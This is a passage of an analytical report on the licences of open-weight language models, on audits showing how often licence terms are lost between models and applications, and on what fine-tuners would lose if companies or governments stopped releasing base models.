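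The position of download sites is less clear. A site like Hugging Face also sells hosted inference, so it arguably distributes models for a commercial purpose. Moonshot itself uploaded K3 to Hugging Face, so it could hardly object to downloads there. Liquid AI's *LFM License* explicitly allows a download site to offer Liquid's models for free, even if the site's owner is above the revenue limit.

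### Mistral and Amazon follow

Mistral's licence for Large 4 defines model hosting similarly but has no revenue threshold, as KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains. Even a one-person start-up that sells hosted access to a fine-tuned Large 4 needs a licence from Mistral. For everyone else, Mistral's terms are simpler than Moonshot's, since large products do not have to display a label. Mistral does not define how much control over the inputs is "meaningful", so it is unclear how the hosting rule applies to products that let customers write almost any prompt.

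According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), Amazon's licence for Ergo has a threshold like Moonshot's and a use policy that bans bypassing the model's safeguards. The licence doesn't mention whether people may train other models on Ergo's answers. It forbids using Ergo to reconstruct its training data, which could hinder researchers who want to find out where the model's views come from.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Revenue limit |
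|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | None |
| Devstral 2 | Any company above the limit | $20 million in the preceding month |
| Kimi K3 | Groups that sell hosted inference or fine-tuning | $20 million in 12 months |
| Mistral Large 4 | Any company that sells hosted access to models | None |
| Amazon Ergo | Groups that sell hosted access to models | $20 million in 12 months |
| Liquid AI's models | Commercial users above the limit | $10 million a year |

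On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the model's release. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page gives it a separate licence label, "kimi-k3.1-pro", so hosting companies should not assume that their terms for K3 also apply to K3.1 Pro.

Amazon and Meta both helped develop the Linux Foundation's permissive licence in 2025, but neither used it for its largest open-weight model in 2026, probably because they wanted revenue from the model. A very large model costs a lot to train, and most people can use it only through a host, which keeps all the revenue if the developer releases the model under the MIT licence. The new licences require hosts to pay the developer a share of that revenue, but most other users are unaffected.

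### Small and mid-sized bases

This reasoning gives developers much less cause to restrict small models, because people can run those on their own computers without a host. The releases of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this pattern. Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, which cover the sizes that hobbyists usually fine-tune, all have Apache licences. Mistral released the 123-billion-parameter Devstral 2 under a licence with a revenue limit and, on the same day, the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2 under Apache. It also chose Apache for Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4, according to RGB's *What Mistral AI builds*, and a modified MIT licence for the larger Medium 3.5, which ConductAtlas lists.

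A volunteer who wants to train a chatbot with an unusual outlook can therefore still get a good base model that has no use policy or revenue limit. The new limits matter more to volunteers who want their model to match the best available, because most of those models are now too big to run at home and come with conditions for hosts.

Small models do not always have permissive licences. Liquid AI specialises in models that run on phones and laptops, and its revenue limit is the lowest of all, though it exempts qualified non-profits and lets people keep their fine-tunes private. Older Llama and Gemma models also keep their restrictions, and many fine-tuners still use them. Terms can vary unpredictably within one family. Alibaba released the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 under Apache but limited the 3-billion version to non-commercial use. For the 72-billion version, it required companies with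 more than 100 million monthly users to get permission, according to IntuitionLabs. A fine-tuner who moved from the 7-billion model to the 3-billion one to save memory would have lost the right to sell the result.

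## Whether licence terms survive down the chain

A use restriction reaches later users only if everyone in between passes it on. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result with an Apache label, and a developer then builds it into an app. The developer sees "Apache" and has no reason to look for Meta's acceptable-use policy. Five recent studies measure how often terms get lost in ways like this. Their main rates vary from 35% to 96%, mostly because the studies count different things.

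### From one model to the next

About a fifth of the models sampled in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) had use restrictions that could be lost down the chain. Of all the models sampled, 17.8% had custom licences that restricted use, and another 3.4% were Gemma models, which are covered by Google's separate use policy. A further 19.2% were Qwen models, mostly under the Apache licence. Alibaba also has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, so many fine-tuners will never see it. It is doubtful whether that policy binds people who accepted only the Apache licence.

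The step from a base model to its derivative matters most for fine-tuners. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of 317,133 language models collected from Hugging Face had no licence in their metadata. Following the licence labels of the rest from parent to child gave 250 distinct sequences, of which 34.8% were incompatible. The most common problem, at 44.7% of the total, was a step from a non-commercial licence to one that allows commercial use. Steps from a restrictive AI licence to an ordinary one made up another 19.3%.

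These shares count each distinct sequence once, even if it occurs thousands of times, so the share of derivatives with a wrong label could be much lower or higher. Ajibode and colleagues also trained a classifier to fill in the missing labels, which raised the incompatible share only slightly, to 36.8%. The classifier predicted the correct licence for 74% of test models. Even a correct prediction is of limited use to a fine-tuner, because it doesn't give anyone permission.

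### From models to applications

In the largest audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at software that uses models. They gathered records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for Python programs that load any of about 9,000 popular models. They checked that the code called the model and scanned each project for licences. They found 362,424 links between models and some 136,000 projects.

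The study treats a licence as a list of permissions, duties and prohibitions, and two licences conflict if one requires something the other forbids. For AI licences with use restrictions, it adds a rule that an application must include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. By this test, 35.5% of the links between models and applications broke the model's licence. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with use-restricted licences kept a licence of that kind.

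Most of the 35.5% depends on the added rule. On the same links, the European Commission's compatibility table, which was not designed for AI licences, gives 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study gives 1.1%. The rule may also require more than the licences do. Many programs download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them. Their developers don't distribute Llama themselves, so Meta's requirement to supply a copy of the agreement arguably doesn't apply to them, and an MIT licence on their code covers only the code. The audit is therefore better evidence that developers fail to mention a model's terms than that they violate them.

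In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found licence conflicts in 52% of 68,778 supply chains for applications built on language models. They marked each licence on 23 points as "can", "cannot" or "must", and counted a conflict wherever the downstream licence was looser than the upstream one. This test is so strict that an MIT-licensed program fails it by using an Apache-licensed model, although developers routinely combine the two. A program with no licence that uses an Apache-licensed model also fails, because it does not repeat Apache's duty to keep notices.

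The evidence on derivatives is thin. The reported percentages for conflicts between a model and its base are all multiples of 1/49, which suggests as few as 49 cases, including two Apache-labelled derivatives of Llama 2.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. They call the loss or replacement of rights and obligations along the way "license laundering". In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. The true figure is probably lower, because they counted the label "other" as undeclared and some uploaders may use it for a custom licence.

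Among the 87,639 chains with a recognizable licence at every step, 37.5% dropped at least one licence type. Permissive labels survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but no type with stronger obligations survived more than 7%of the time. A dropped label is not always a breach, because it is unsettled whether a model trained on a dataset must follow that dataset's licence.

In this sample, use-restricted labels survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, ten times the share in the 2025 audit but still very low. Of the 321 labelled applications that use StarCoder, a code-writing model, 314 no longer carried its type of licence. The two audits cover different models. The later one includes only models that name their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, so it presumably leaves out Meta's own Llama releases.

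### Permissive labels without the licence text

Even permissive licences have conditions, chiefly keeping the licence text and copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the full text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations passed.

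| Study | Sample | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajibode and colleagues | 250 distinct sequences of model licences | Incompatible licences in the sequence | 34.8% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links from model to application | Application's licences conflict with the model's, or omit its terms | 35.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 68,778 supply chains of applications | A downstream licence is looser on any point | 52% |
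| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026, on laundering | 232,270 chains from dataset to application | At least one item has no declared licence | 62.3% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026, on permissive labels | 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache or BSD | Full licence text is missing | 95.8% |

None of these rates is the share of community fine-tunes that violate their base model's licence.

### Harmless and serious lapses

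The most common problem in the table is also the least serious. In most cases, the main loss is that the original developer gets less credit. The researchers warn that without the licence text, reuse may no longer be covered by the licence and may be subject to ordinary copyright. That is possible in theory, but a company that labels its own model Apache could hardly sue someone for relying on that label.

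A wrong label is more serious, because the person who chose it may have had no right to grant the permissions it states. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label although the rights holders had not agreed to this. Similarly, if a derivative of Qwen2.5-3B is labelled without the original's non-commercial restriction, a start-up that builds a product on it may find out only after launch that it needed Alibaba's permission.

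If a fine-tune's licence omits the base model's use restrictions, the omission matters in practice only if someone then uses the model in a way those restrictions forbid. A Llama fine-tune that expresses strong political opinions and is labelled as Apache-licensed probably breaks Meta's rules on naming and notices, but not its use policy.

### Why terms get lost

According to Jewitt and colleagues' audit of permissive labels, Hugging Face requires a licence but does not enforce the requirement. Uploaders mostly state the licence in the model card, whereas developers on GitHub by convention put the full text in a separate file, which the next developer copies along with the code. Many hobbyists let their training software write the model card, so a missing or wrong licence line can easily go unnoticed.

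Merges make the problem worse because they have several parents. If one parent has a correct Llama label and the other a mistaken Apache label, the person who merges them may choose whichever is more convenient. After filling in missing metadata, Ajibode and colleagues found that many merges that had seemed to stand alone belonged to longer chains.

Companies can buy tools that trace every component of ordinary software and warn about incompatible licences. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, no such tool follows a chain from a Hugging Face dataset through a model to a GitHub application. Hugging Face could catch some errors when people upload models, since it already asks them to name the parent model.

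People who ignore licence conflicts also face few consequences. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to the developers. Eleven developers confirmed the problem, and eight of them fixed it. Nine disagreed, and forty had not replied when the study appeared. Half of the sampled licence discussions on Hugging Face model pages were still open, compared with 12% on GitHub.

### Gates and removals

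Some publishers put their models behind a gate. Longpre and colleagues describe how users on Hugging Face often get through by agreeing to share their username and email address, though some publishers ask for more information or make users accept specific terms. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Meta gave Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses for Llama 2. A gate gives the publisher a direct agreement with each person who downloads the model there, but it also causes delays. Requests for access were the most common topic related to access and licensing in the Hugging Face discussions that *When Models Meet Users* (2026) analyses.

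A download gate controls access only through the page it is on. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes releasing the Swiss public model's weights under the Apache licence, behind a gate that records each user's agreement to a use policy. The licence lets any of those users upload a copy elsewhere without a gate. Regional limits, such as Meta's exclusion of the European Union for Llama 4, have the same weakness, because someone who downloads a compressed copy from a hobbyist's page may never have to state where they live.

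Hosting sites can also remove a model. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board. The company's staff wrote that they could not find a licence or gate that would limit the model to research. The Apache licence of its base model, GPT-J, allowed the fine-tuner to publish the result, but Hugging Face still decided whether to host it. Outside groups can force withdrawals too, as the Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for copyright holders, did with the Books3 dataset in 2023.

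Companies don't always ask for removal. In January 2024, someone uploaded a leaked Mistral model, based on Llama 2, to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive suggested that the uploader credit the company, and hobbyists went on to use the model in merges.

### Who bears the risk

Most hobbyists can ignore licence terms without much risk. A company would first have to find the derivative and show where it came from. Watermarking could help, and *Mark Your LLM* (2025) explores it as a way to detect unlicensed use of open models. The company would then have to pursue an individual who may be anonymous and have little money. The models on Hugging Face are therefore probably more varied than they would be if everyone followed the terms.

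Universities, public bodies and established firms are easier to identify and have more to lose from a lawsuit. In 2024 a French appeals court ordered the telephone company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating an open-source software licence, and an earlier American suit over open-source software targeted the retailer Best Buy. A company such as Meta might find it harder to win such a case, because copyright in model weights is much less established than copyright in software. A public broadcaster's lawyers may still prefer to avoid the risk of going to court.

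*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the sources of four well-documented models. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face used a mathematics dataset filtered by a classifier that had learned from Llama 3's ratings. The Llama 3 licence barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but it is unclear whether that ban covers such indirect use. SmolLM3's model card does not name Llama as a source behind its training data.

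The Allen Institute took more care with Olmo 3. It followed published recipes for mathematics and programming data but used Alibaba's Qwen models in place of Llama. From another dataset, it kept only the reasoning examples made without Llama. This lowered its legal risk but made Olmo more dependent on Alibaba. Strict licence terms can therefore push the most careful developers towards Alibaba, which already supplies most base models.

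Other researchers avoid the issue by not releasing a derivative. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of how models represent truth, lists the terms of each base model used and releases code and summary results without weights or adapters. It doesn't give licensing as the reason, but a cautious university could well make the same choice to avoid licensing problems.

Widespread violations also let a company enforce its terms selectively. If the Dublin group forgot to display "Built with Llama", Meta could end its licence on that ground, even if Meta's real objection was to the chatbot's account of the referendum. It probably wouldn't help the group much to point out that thousands of other derivatives might have the same fault. The audits don't show any company doing this, but the possibility alone gives a cautious publisher a reason to avoid controversial views.

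Much of this exposure would be easy to remove. In the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. A fine-tuner can often make a similar fix by copying the base model's licence and notices into the new repository and correcting the label.

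## What fine-tuners lose if companies stop releasing bases

A fine-tuner who follows every licence term still depends on a company for the next base model. Alibaba can't take back Qwen3-8B, but it has no duty to publish a successor. A company may stop publishing weights, publish only its small or older models, publish an instruct model without its pretrained base, or publish models too large for a community to train. A government may also restrict who can release or use the weights.

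### What Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek hold back

Meta nearly stopped releasing open-weight models, and it has resumed with only a small model and an older large one. It released few between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and it kept its Muse Spark models closed at first. Muse Glimmer has only 30 billion parameters. The 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open followed in October, but Lambert thinks it is a safety-tuned version of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta had already launched version 1.3 by then. A few days earlier, Meta had also unveiled Muse Wonder, a stronger model whose weights it does not publish.

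Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026 without publishing its weights. Customers pay to use it through Alibaba's own services. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a change from earlier Qwen flagships, but Interconnected noted in July that Alibaba had already experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its cloud. Few volunteers could have trained a model of this size anyway. They would lose much more if Alibaba stopped publishing small models, and this launch doesn't show whether it will.

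Staff changes at Qwen have added to the uncertainty. Alibaba put the researcher Dayiheng Liu in charge of the Qwen language models after several reorganizations, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. On 27 November, the Qwen team denied a report that Zhou Hao, who oversees post-training, had left, and said it would sue the publisher (TechNode, *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor*, 2026). None of this shows what Alibaba will release, but new managers can change a release policy quickly, and fine-tuners would have no say.

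On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy on when it will hold a model back. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model needs separate approvals for online use and for the release of its weights. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

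- If the model is weaker than the strongest downloadable one, DeepSeek can publish the weights under its normal procedures.
- If it matches or beats that model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test it without server-side filters and get approval from an ethics committee.
- If it reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if an analysis shows a safety margin.

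Under these rules, what DeepSeek publishes depends partly on what its rivals publish. If Alibaba and Moonshot stopped releasing strong models, the strongest downloadable model would improve more slowly. More of DeepSeek's new models would then exceed it and need special approval, which could make DeepSeek more cautious about releasing them.

### Missing pretrained bases and giant models

Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss are the clearest cases of models that came out only as finished assistants.

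Safety testing may lead more companies to withhold their base models. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because people can run it without Meta's filters. DeepSeek's test without filters gives the company a similar reason to train restrictions into the weights. A pretrained base has had little or no safety training, so a cautious company might publish the assistant and withhold the base. No company seems to have given this reason for withholding a base, so the connection is a guess.

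Other models are available in full but too large for most groups to train. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Full training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, the corrections and the optimizer's extra numbers. For Kimi K3, that comes to

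2.8 × 10¹² × 16 bytes = 44.8 terabytes

44,800 / 80 = 560 H100s

At $2 per chip-hour, 560 H100s cost $1,120 an hour. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 gigabytes by the same rule, which fits on two chips. Training an adapter for Kimi K3 would take far less memory than full training, but the frozen weights alone fill 20 chips.

People with one GPU have to use much weaker models. In September 2026, the best open model that ran on a single GPU scored 23 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Mozilla. The best one that ran on a single server was 10 points behind.

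### The debate in Washington

American officials spent much of 2026 discussing how to discourage the use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios reporting, says that in July they were weighing procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and other regulatory pressure. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with listed organisations. The article suggests that listing a laboratory would effectively block American access to its technology. That looks too strong, because Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its weights.

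By autumn 2026, the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of procurement restrictions, technical defences and support for American alternatives. In September, The Star reported that Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November, officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, 2026).

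On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report that compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees warn that replacing a model and its derivatives can take months. They also argue that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. Research on inheritance partly supports this, but it applies equally to American models. The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

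None of these measures would stop a hobbyist from training a copy of Qwen3-8B at home. Khawam (2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Hugging Face, an American site that most fine-tuners use, is an obvious one. Hosting companies are another, especially those that need a contract with a Chinese developer. Universities and public bodies might also avoid Chinese bases because they expect trouble later.

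### China's limits on release

The Chinese government could restrict the supply more directly. In July 2026, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November.

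China's draft export rules could restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed that size, though the draft names no models. A post by an account linked to the state broadcaster gives two other thresholds: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or capabilities among the world's top ten. The rules would also restrict models of any size trained on "important data" and ban exports of those trained on "core data", according to the same post, as summarized by Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

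Most fine-tuners use models far below the numerical limits. For Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, the rule of six operations per parameter and token gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. It would therefore not affect existing copies of Qwen.

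The rules exclude access through APIs, websites and apps, while exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licences, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company with a very large model could therefore sell access abroad without a licence but might need one to publish the weights, which gives it one more reason to keep the model closed.

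So far, the government does not seem to be ending open releases. The broadcaster-linked account wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release and license their models abroad. It did not mention Alibaba, but that doesn't mean officials had refused it anything. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that China's leaders want both openness and control and have not yet decided how to balance them. The Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply if it wanted to.

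### Why companies release weights

Companies publish weights for different reasons, so different events could make them stop. Moonshot needed to become known abroad and lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted its models. A company that is already well known gains less from a free release, and one with plenty of chips may prefer to serve customers itself.

Alibaba runs a large cloud business. Someone who starts with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers or pay for Qwen4-Max. But competitors can host the free models too, and if they take enough of the revenue, closed models will look more attractive to Alibaba.

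Lambert also mentions companies that want to "commoditize their complements", which means making the products people use alongside their own cheap. Nvidia is the clearest case, since a free model can create demand for its chips no matter who trained it. That probably makes Nvidia one of the more reliable corporate suppliers. Meta also wants cheap models for its own products, but it could have less reason to give them away if it earns significant revenue from closed models such as Muse Wonder.

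Open releases may also help with recruitment, because researchers can show others what they have built. Lambert, who worked on Olmo, lists a distinctive career path among the reasons for building open models. There is little evidence of how much this influences company executives. A laboratory that already attracts enough researchers could presumably recruit without open releases.

National policy matters most in China. The House committees quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and see open releases as an attempt to make other countries dependent. State support probably makes losses on free models easier to bear, but Moonshot also had good commercial reasons to release its models. The government's interest could weaken once Chinese models are widely used, or if officials start to worry more about misuse than influence.

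Concern about misuse has grown as the models have become more capable. According to the House committees, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing. This is a strong reason to withhold the most capable models, but it does little to justify withholding an 8-billion-parameter base.

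American companies may also influence how good the next Chinese bases are. The House committees conclude that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers comes from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic introduced measures against this in October, according to Zhou. If those measures work, Chinese companies could keep publishing weights, but their models might improve more slowly.

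### What lasts and what ages

Weights do not wear out, so anyone with a copy of Qwen3-8B can keep running and training it. Software support can also last for years. vLLM's tests still download OPT-125M, which Meta released in May 2022. Rarely used architectures are more likely to lose support because volunteers have less reason to maintain the code.

A model's knowledge goes out of date. A model from 2025 has no information about later elections, parties or court rulings, so its account of a political dispute can become wrong even if its values have not changed. Continued pretraining can update its knowledge. Judging by the cost of the SEA-LION run, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of new text would cost about $9,000. The group would also have to collect the text, keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned, and repeat the post-training. For many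 uses, it would be simpler to give the model current documents along with each question.

Old bases also fall further behind as other models improve. Mozilla estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones. If all companies stopped publishing weights and closed models continued to improve at the same rate, the gap would be about sixteen months after a year. People who want a chatbot to explain a religious tradition could probably accept that, but many users would choose the more capable assistant even if they preferred the older model's outlook.

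The work and expense of moving to a new base depend on the project. Aiconic could reuse its Telegram messages and repeat its $1.50 training run on another model, but it would have to reformat the conversations, adjust its settings and test the result. SEA-LION would have to repeat continued pretraining, which costs thousands of dollars or more. Adapters and merges do not transfer to a new base.

Fine-tuners who switch to a different base may also have to update their preference data. They may have built it by collecting the old model's answers and marking the better ones. A different model makes different mistakes, so those comparisons may no longer address its problems. Fine-tuners who care about a derivative's values should also repeat the value tests.

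### What happened after Llama's decline

Fine-tuners can leave a leading model family quickly, as they did with Llama. Judging by Lambert and Brand's figures, Meta's share of new derivatives fell from its August 2024 peak to about 10% in nine months or less, then levelled off.

This is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a company stopped releasing models. Meta was still publishing new Llama versions during most of the decline, and fine-tuners had a better alternative in Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. If a leading developer stopped and nobody offered a better base, fine-tuners might stay with the old one much longer. Monthly shares also don't show whether existing fine-tuners switched to Qwen or newcomers chose it.

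People who used Llama through hosting services abandoned it more completely than fine-tuners did. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of text from the ten most used open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. These users can often switch by changing the model's name in their software. Fine-tuners have to adapt their training data and tested settings, which may explain why some stayed.

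Downloads did not fall much when new derivatives declined. Cumulative downloads of Llama models rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, so almost a third came in those last six months. Automated downloads probably account for part of this, and Lambert and Brand also stopped filtering out unusual spikes in the newer data. Still, old Llama models evidently remained in use, including in research. Several 2026 experiments on values, including those of Liu and colleagues, used Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released in July 2024.

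Existing derivatives remain based on Llama unless someone retrains them on another base, and many hobbyists have moved on to other projects. Models whose makers have lost interest are therefore the most likely to fall out of use, even though their files remain online.

### If Qwen stopped tomorrow

If Alibaba stopped publishing weights today, existing Qwen models would remain available, and little would change for the first few months. Fine-tuners would then have to choose among the following families.

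| Size in parameters | Substitutes | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 billion | Smaller Gemma 4 models, Ministral 3 | Fewer sizes to choose from |
| About 30 billion | Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Nemotron 3 | Nvidia's models have their own licence |
| About 120 billion | gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 | gpt-oss has no pretrained base |
| Above 500 billion | Nemotron 3, Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4, Amazon Ergo | Custom licences; too large for most groups |

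Small models matter most here, because models below 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Neither Amazon's Ergo nor gpt-oss helps at this size. Fine-tuners would mainly depend on Google and Mistral, with some models from Nvidia, IBM and Liquid AI.

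It is hard to say how far behind Qwen these small models are. Fine-tuners have clearly preferred Qwen to Gemma, but Gemma had a restrictive licence until April 2026, and Qwen came in more sizes. Gemma is already the better choice for some languages, as the Armenian team found when it compared tokenizers.

Fine-tuners should find good substitutes at about 120 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand found that gpt-oss 120B and the similar-sized Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times as many downloads as is typical for their size and time since release. These figures measure popularity rather than quality, but popular models tend to have good software support and many users who share advice.

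Among the largest models, Lambert ranks Meta's Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and below Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in mid-July. Meta released its model in mid-October, so it was roughly three to four months behind these Chinese developers. Lambert also observes that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality, which suggests that many people would switch to Western models with little persuasion.

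SEA-LION has already switched from Qwen3.6 to Nvidia's Nemotron 3, and had to accept a tokenizer that is inefficient for Khmer, Lao and Tamil. Speakers of languages with little commercial value would probably lose more than English speakers if Qwen disappeared.

Projects that do not build on Qwen would be affected too. Developers have used Qwen models to generate training data for Olmo 3, Typhoon-S and SEA-LION. They could keep using old Qwen models or switch to others, but models trained on a replacement's output would pick up some of its tendencies.

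The supply of base models would stay about as concentrated as before if one company took over most of Qwen's position, as Alibaba took over Meta's, but would become more varied if fine-tuners spread out over several model families. Judging by history, a single successor is more likely. Fine-tuners tend to choose the best base available, and Lambert and Brand note that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption.

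### Bases from public and non-profit projects

A few organisations publish models with their training data and code, so that other people can repeat or continue the work.

| Project | Developer | Main sizes | Releases | Known computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 7 and 32 billion | February 2024, November 2024, November 2025 | $2.75 million for the 32-billion reasoning model |
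| Apertus | Swiss public universities | 8 and 70 billion | 2025 and 2026 | Trained on public supercomputers |
| SmolLM | Hugging Face | Up to 3 billion | SmolLM2 in October 2024, SmolLM3 in 2025 | Under about $1 million for SmolLM3, at $2 per GPU-hour |
| Marin | Marin community and Open Athena | 8 and 32 billion | Since 2025 | No comparable figure |

These projects cover most of the sizes that hobbyists use and release new versions at a reasonable pace. The second generation of OLMo came nine months after the first, and the third came twelve months after that. Alibaba took seven months to get from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and ten more to get to Qwen3.5. The larger difference is in breadth, since the Qwen3 family has 66 models and no public project comes close to that number.

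Quality is a more serious problem. A base that is slightly worse than Qwen attracts few fine-tuners as long as Qwen is free, which helps explain why Olmo has a small share of derivatives. But low use today understates the value of these projects as a fallback. If companies stopped publishing small models, Olmo or Apertus would only have to be better than an ageing Qwen to attract fine-tuners.

Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 are also less independent than they look. Olmo 3 relied on Qwen for part of its training data, and SmolLM3 used data that Llama had helped to filter. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion in September 2026 for Hugging Face, the company that makes SmolLM. The chipmaker therefore owns both SmolLM and the site from which most people download all the other models. Nvidia has good reasons to keep both going, but a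 community that wants to depend less on large companies cannot count SmolLM as a public source of base models.

The main advantage of fully open projects is that outsiders can take them over. If the Allen Institute ran out of money, another group could start from Olmo 3's data, code and intermediate checkpoints. If Alibaba stopped releasing base models, people who fine-tune them would still have the final weights but not the materials to build the next version.

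### The ATOM Project

Lambert launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, in August 2025. It calls for American laboratories with 10,000 or more advanced chips each to work on open models. At $2 an hour, 10,000 chips cost

10,000 × 8,760 × $2 = $175 million a year

That is about 64 times the computing time used to train Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A laboratory of this size could run many experiments and train models much larger than Olmo. It would cost far less than governments spend on many other kinds of infrastructure, and its work would remain available if companies stopped releasing base models.

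The proposal has gained political support, at least in general terms. The House committees' recommendations begin with building an American alternative, and the bill in Congress has a similar aim. Meanwhile, American companies have done some of this work themselves. Lambert estimates that Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Supporters of the proposal can reply that Meta had published little for more than a year before Muse Spark Open and could stop again.

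Fine-tuners have good reasons not to rely on such a laboratory. It would need new funding every year, and politicians who paid for it to compete with China might lose interest once American companies were ahead. If it reached the frontier, its managers would share the worries about misuse that now make DeepSeek and Meta cautious, and they might also keep their strongest models closed. It would add only one or a few suppliers, probably with mostly English data and American assumptions. A Thai or Armenian group would have another good base but no more influence over what went into it than it has over Qwen.

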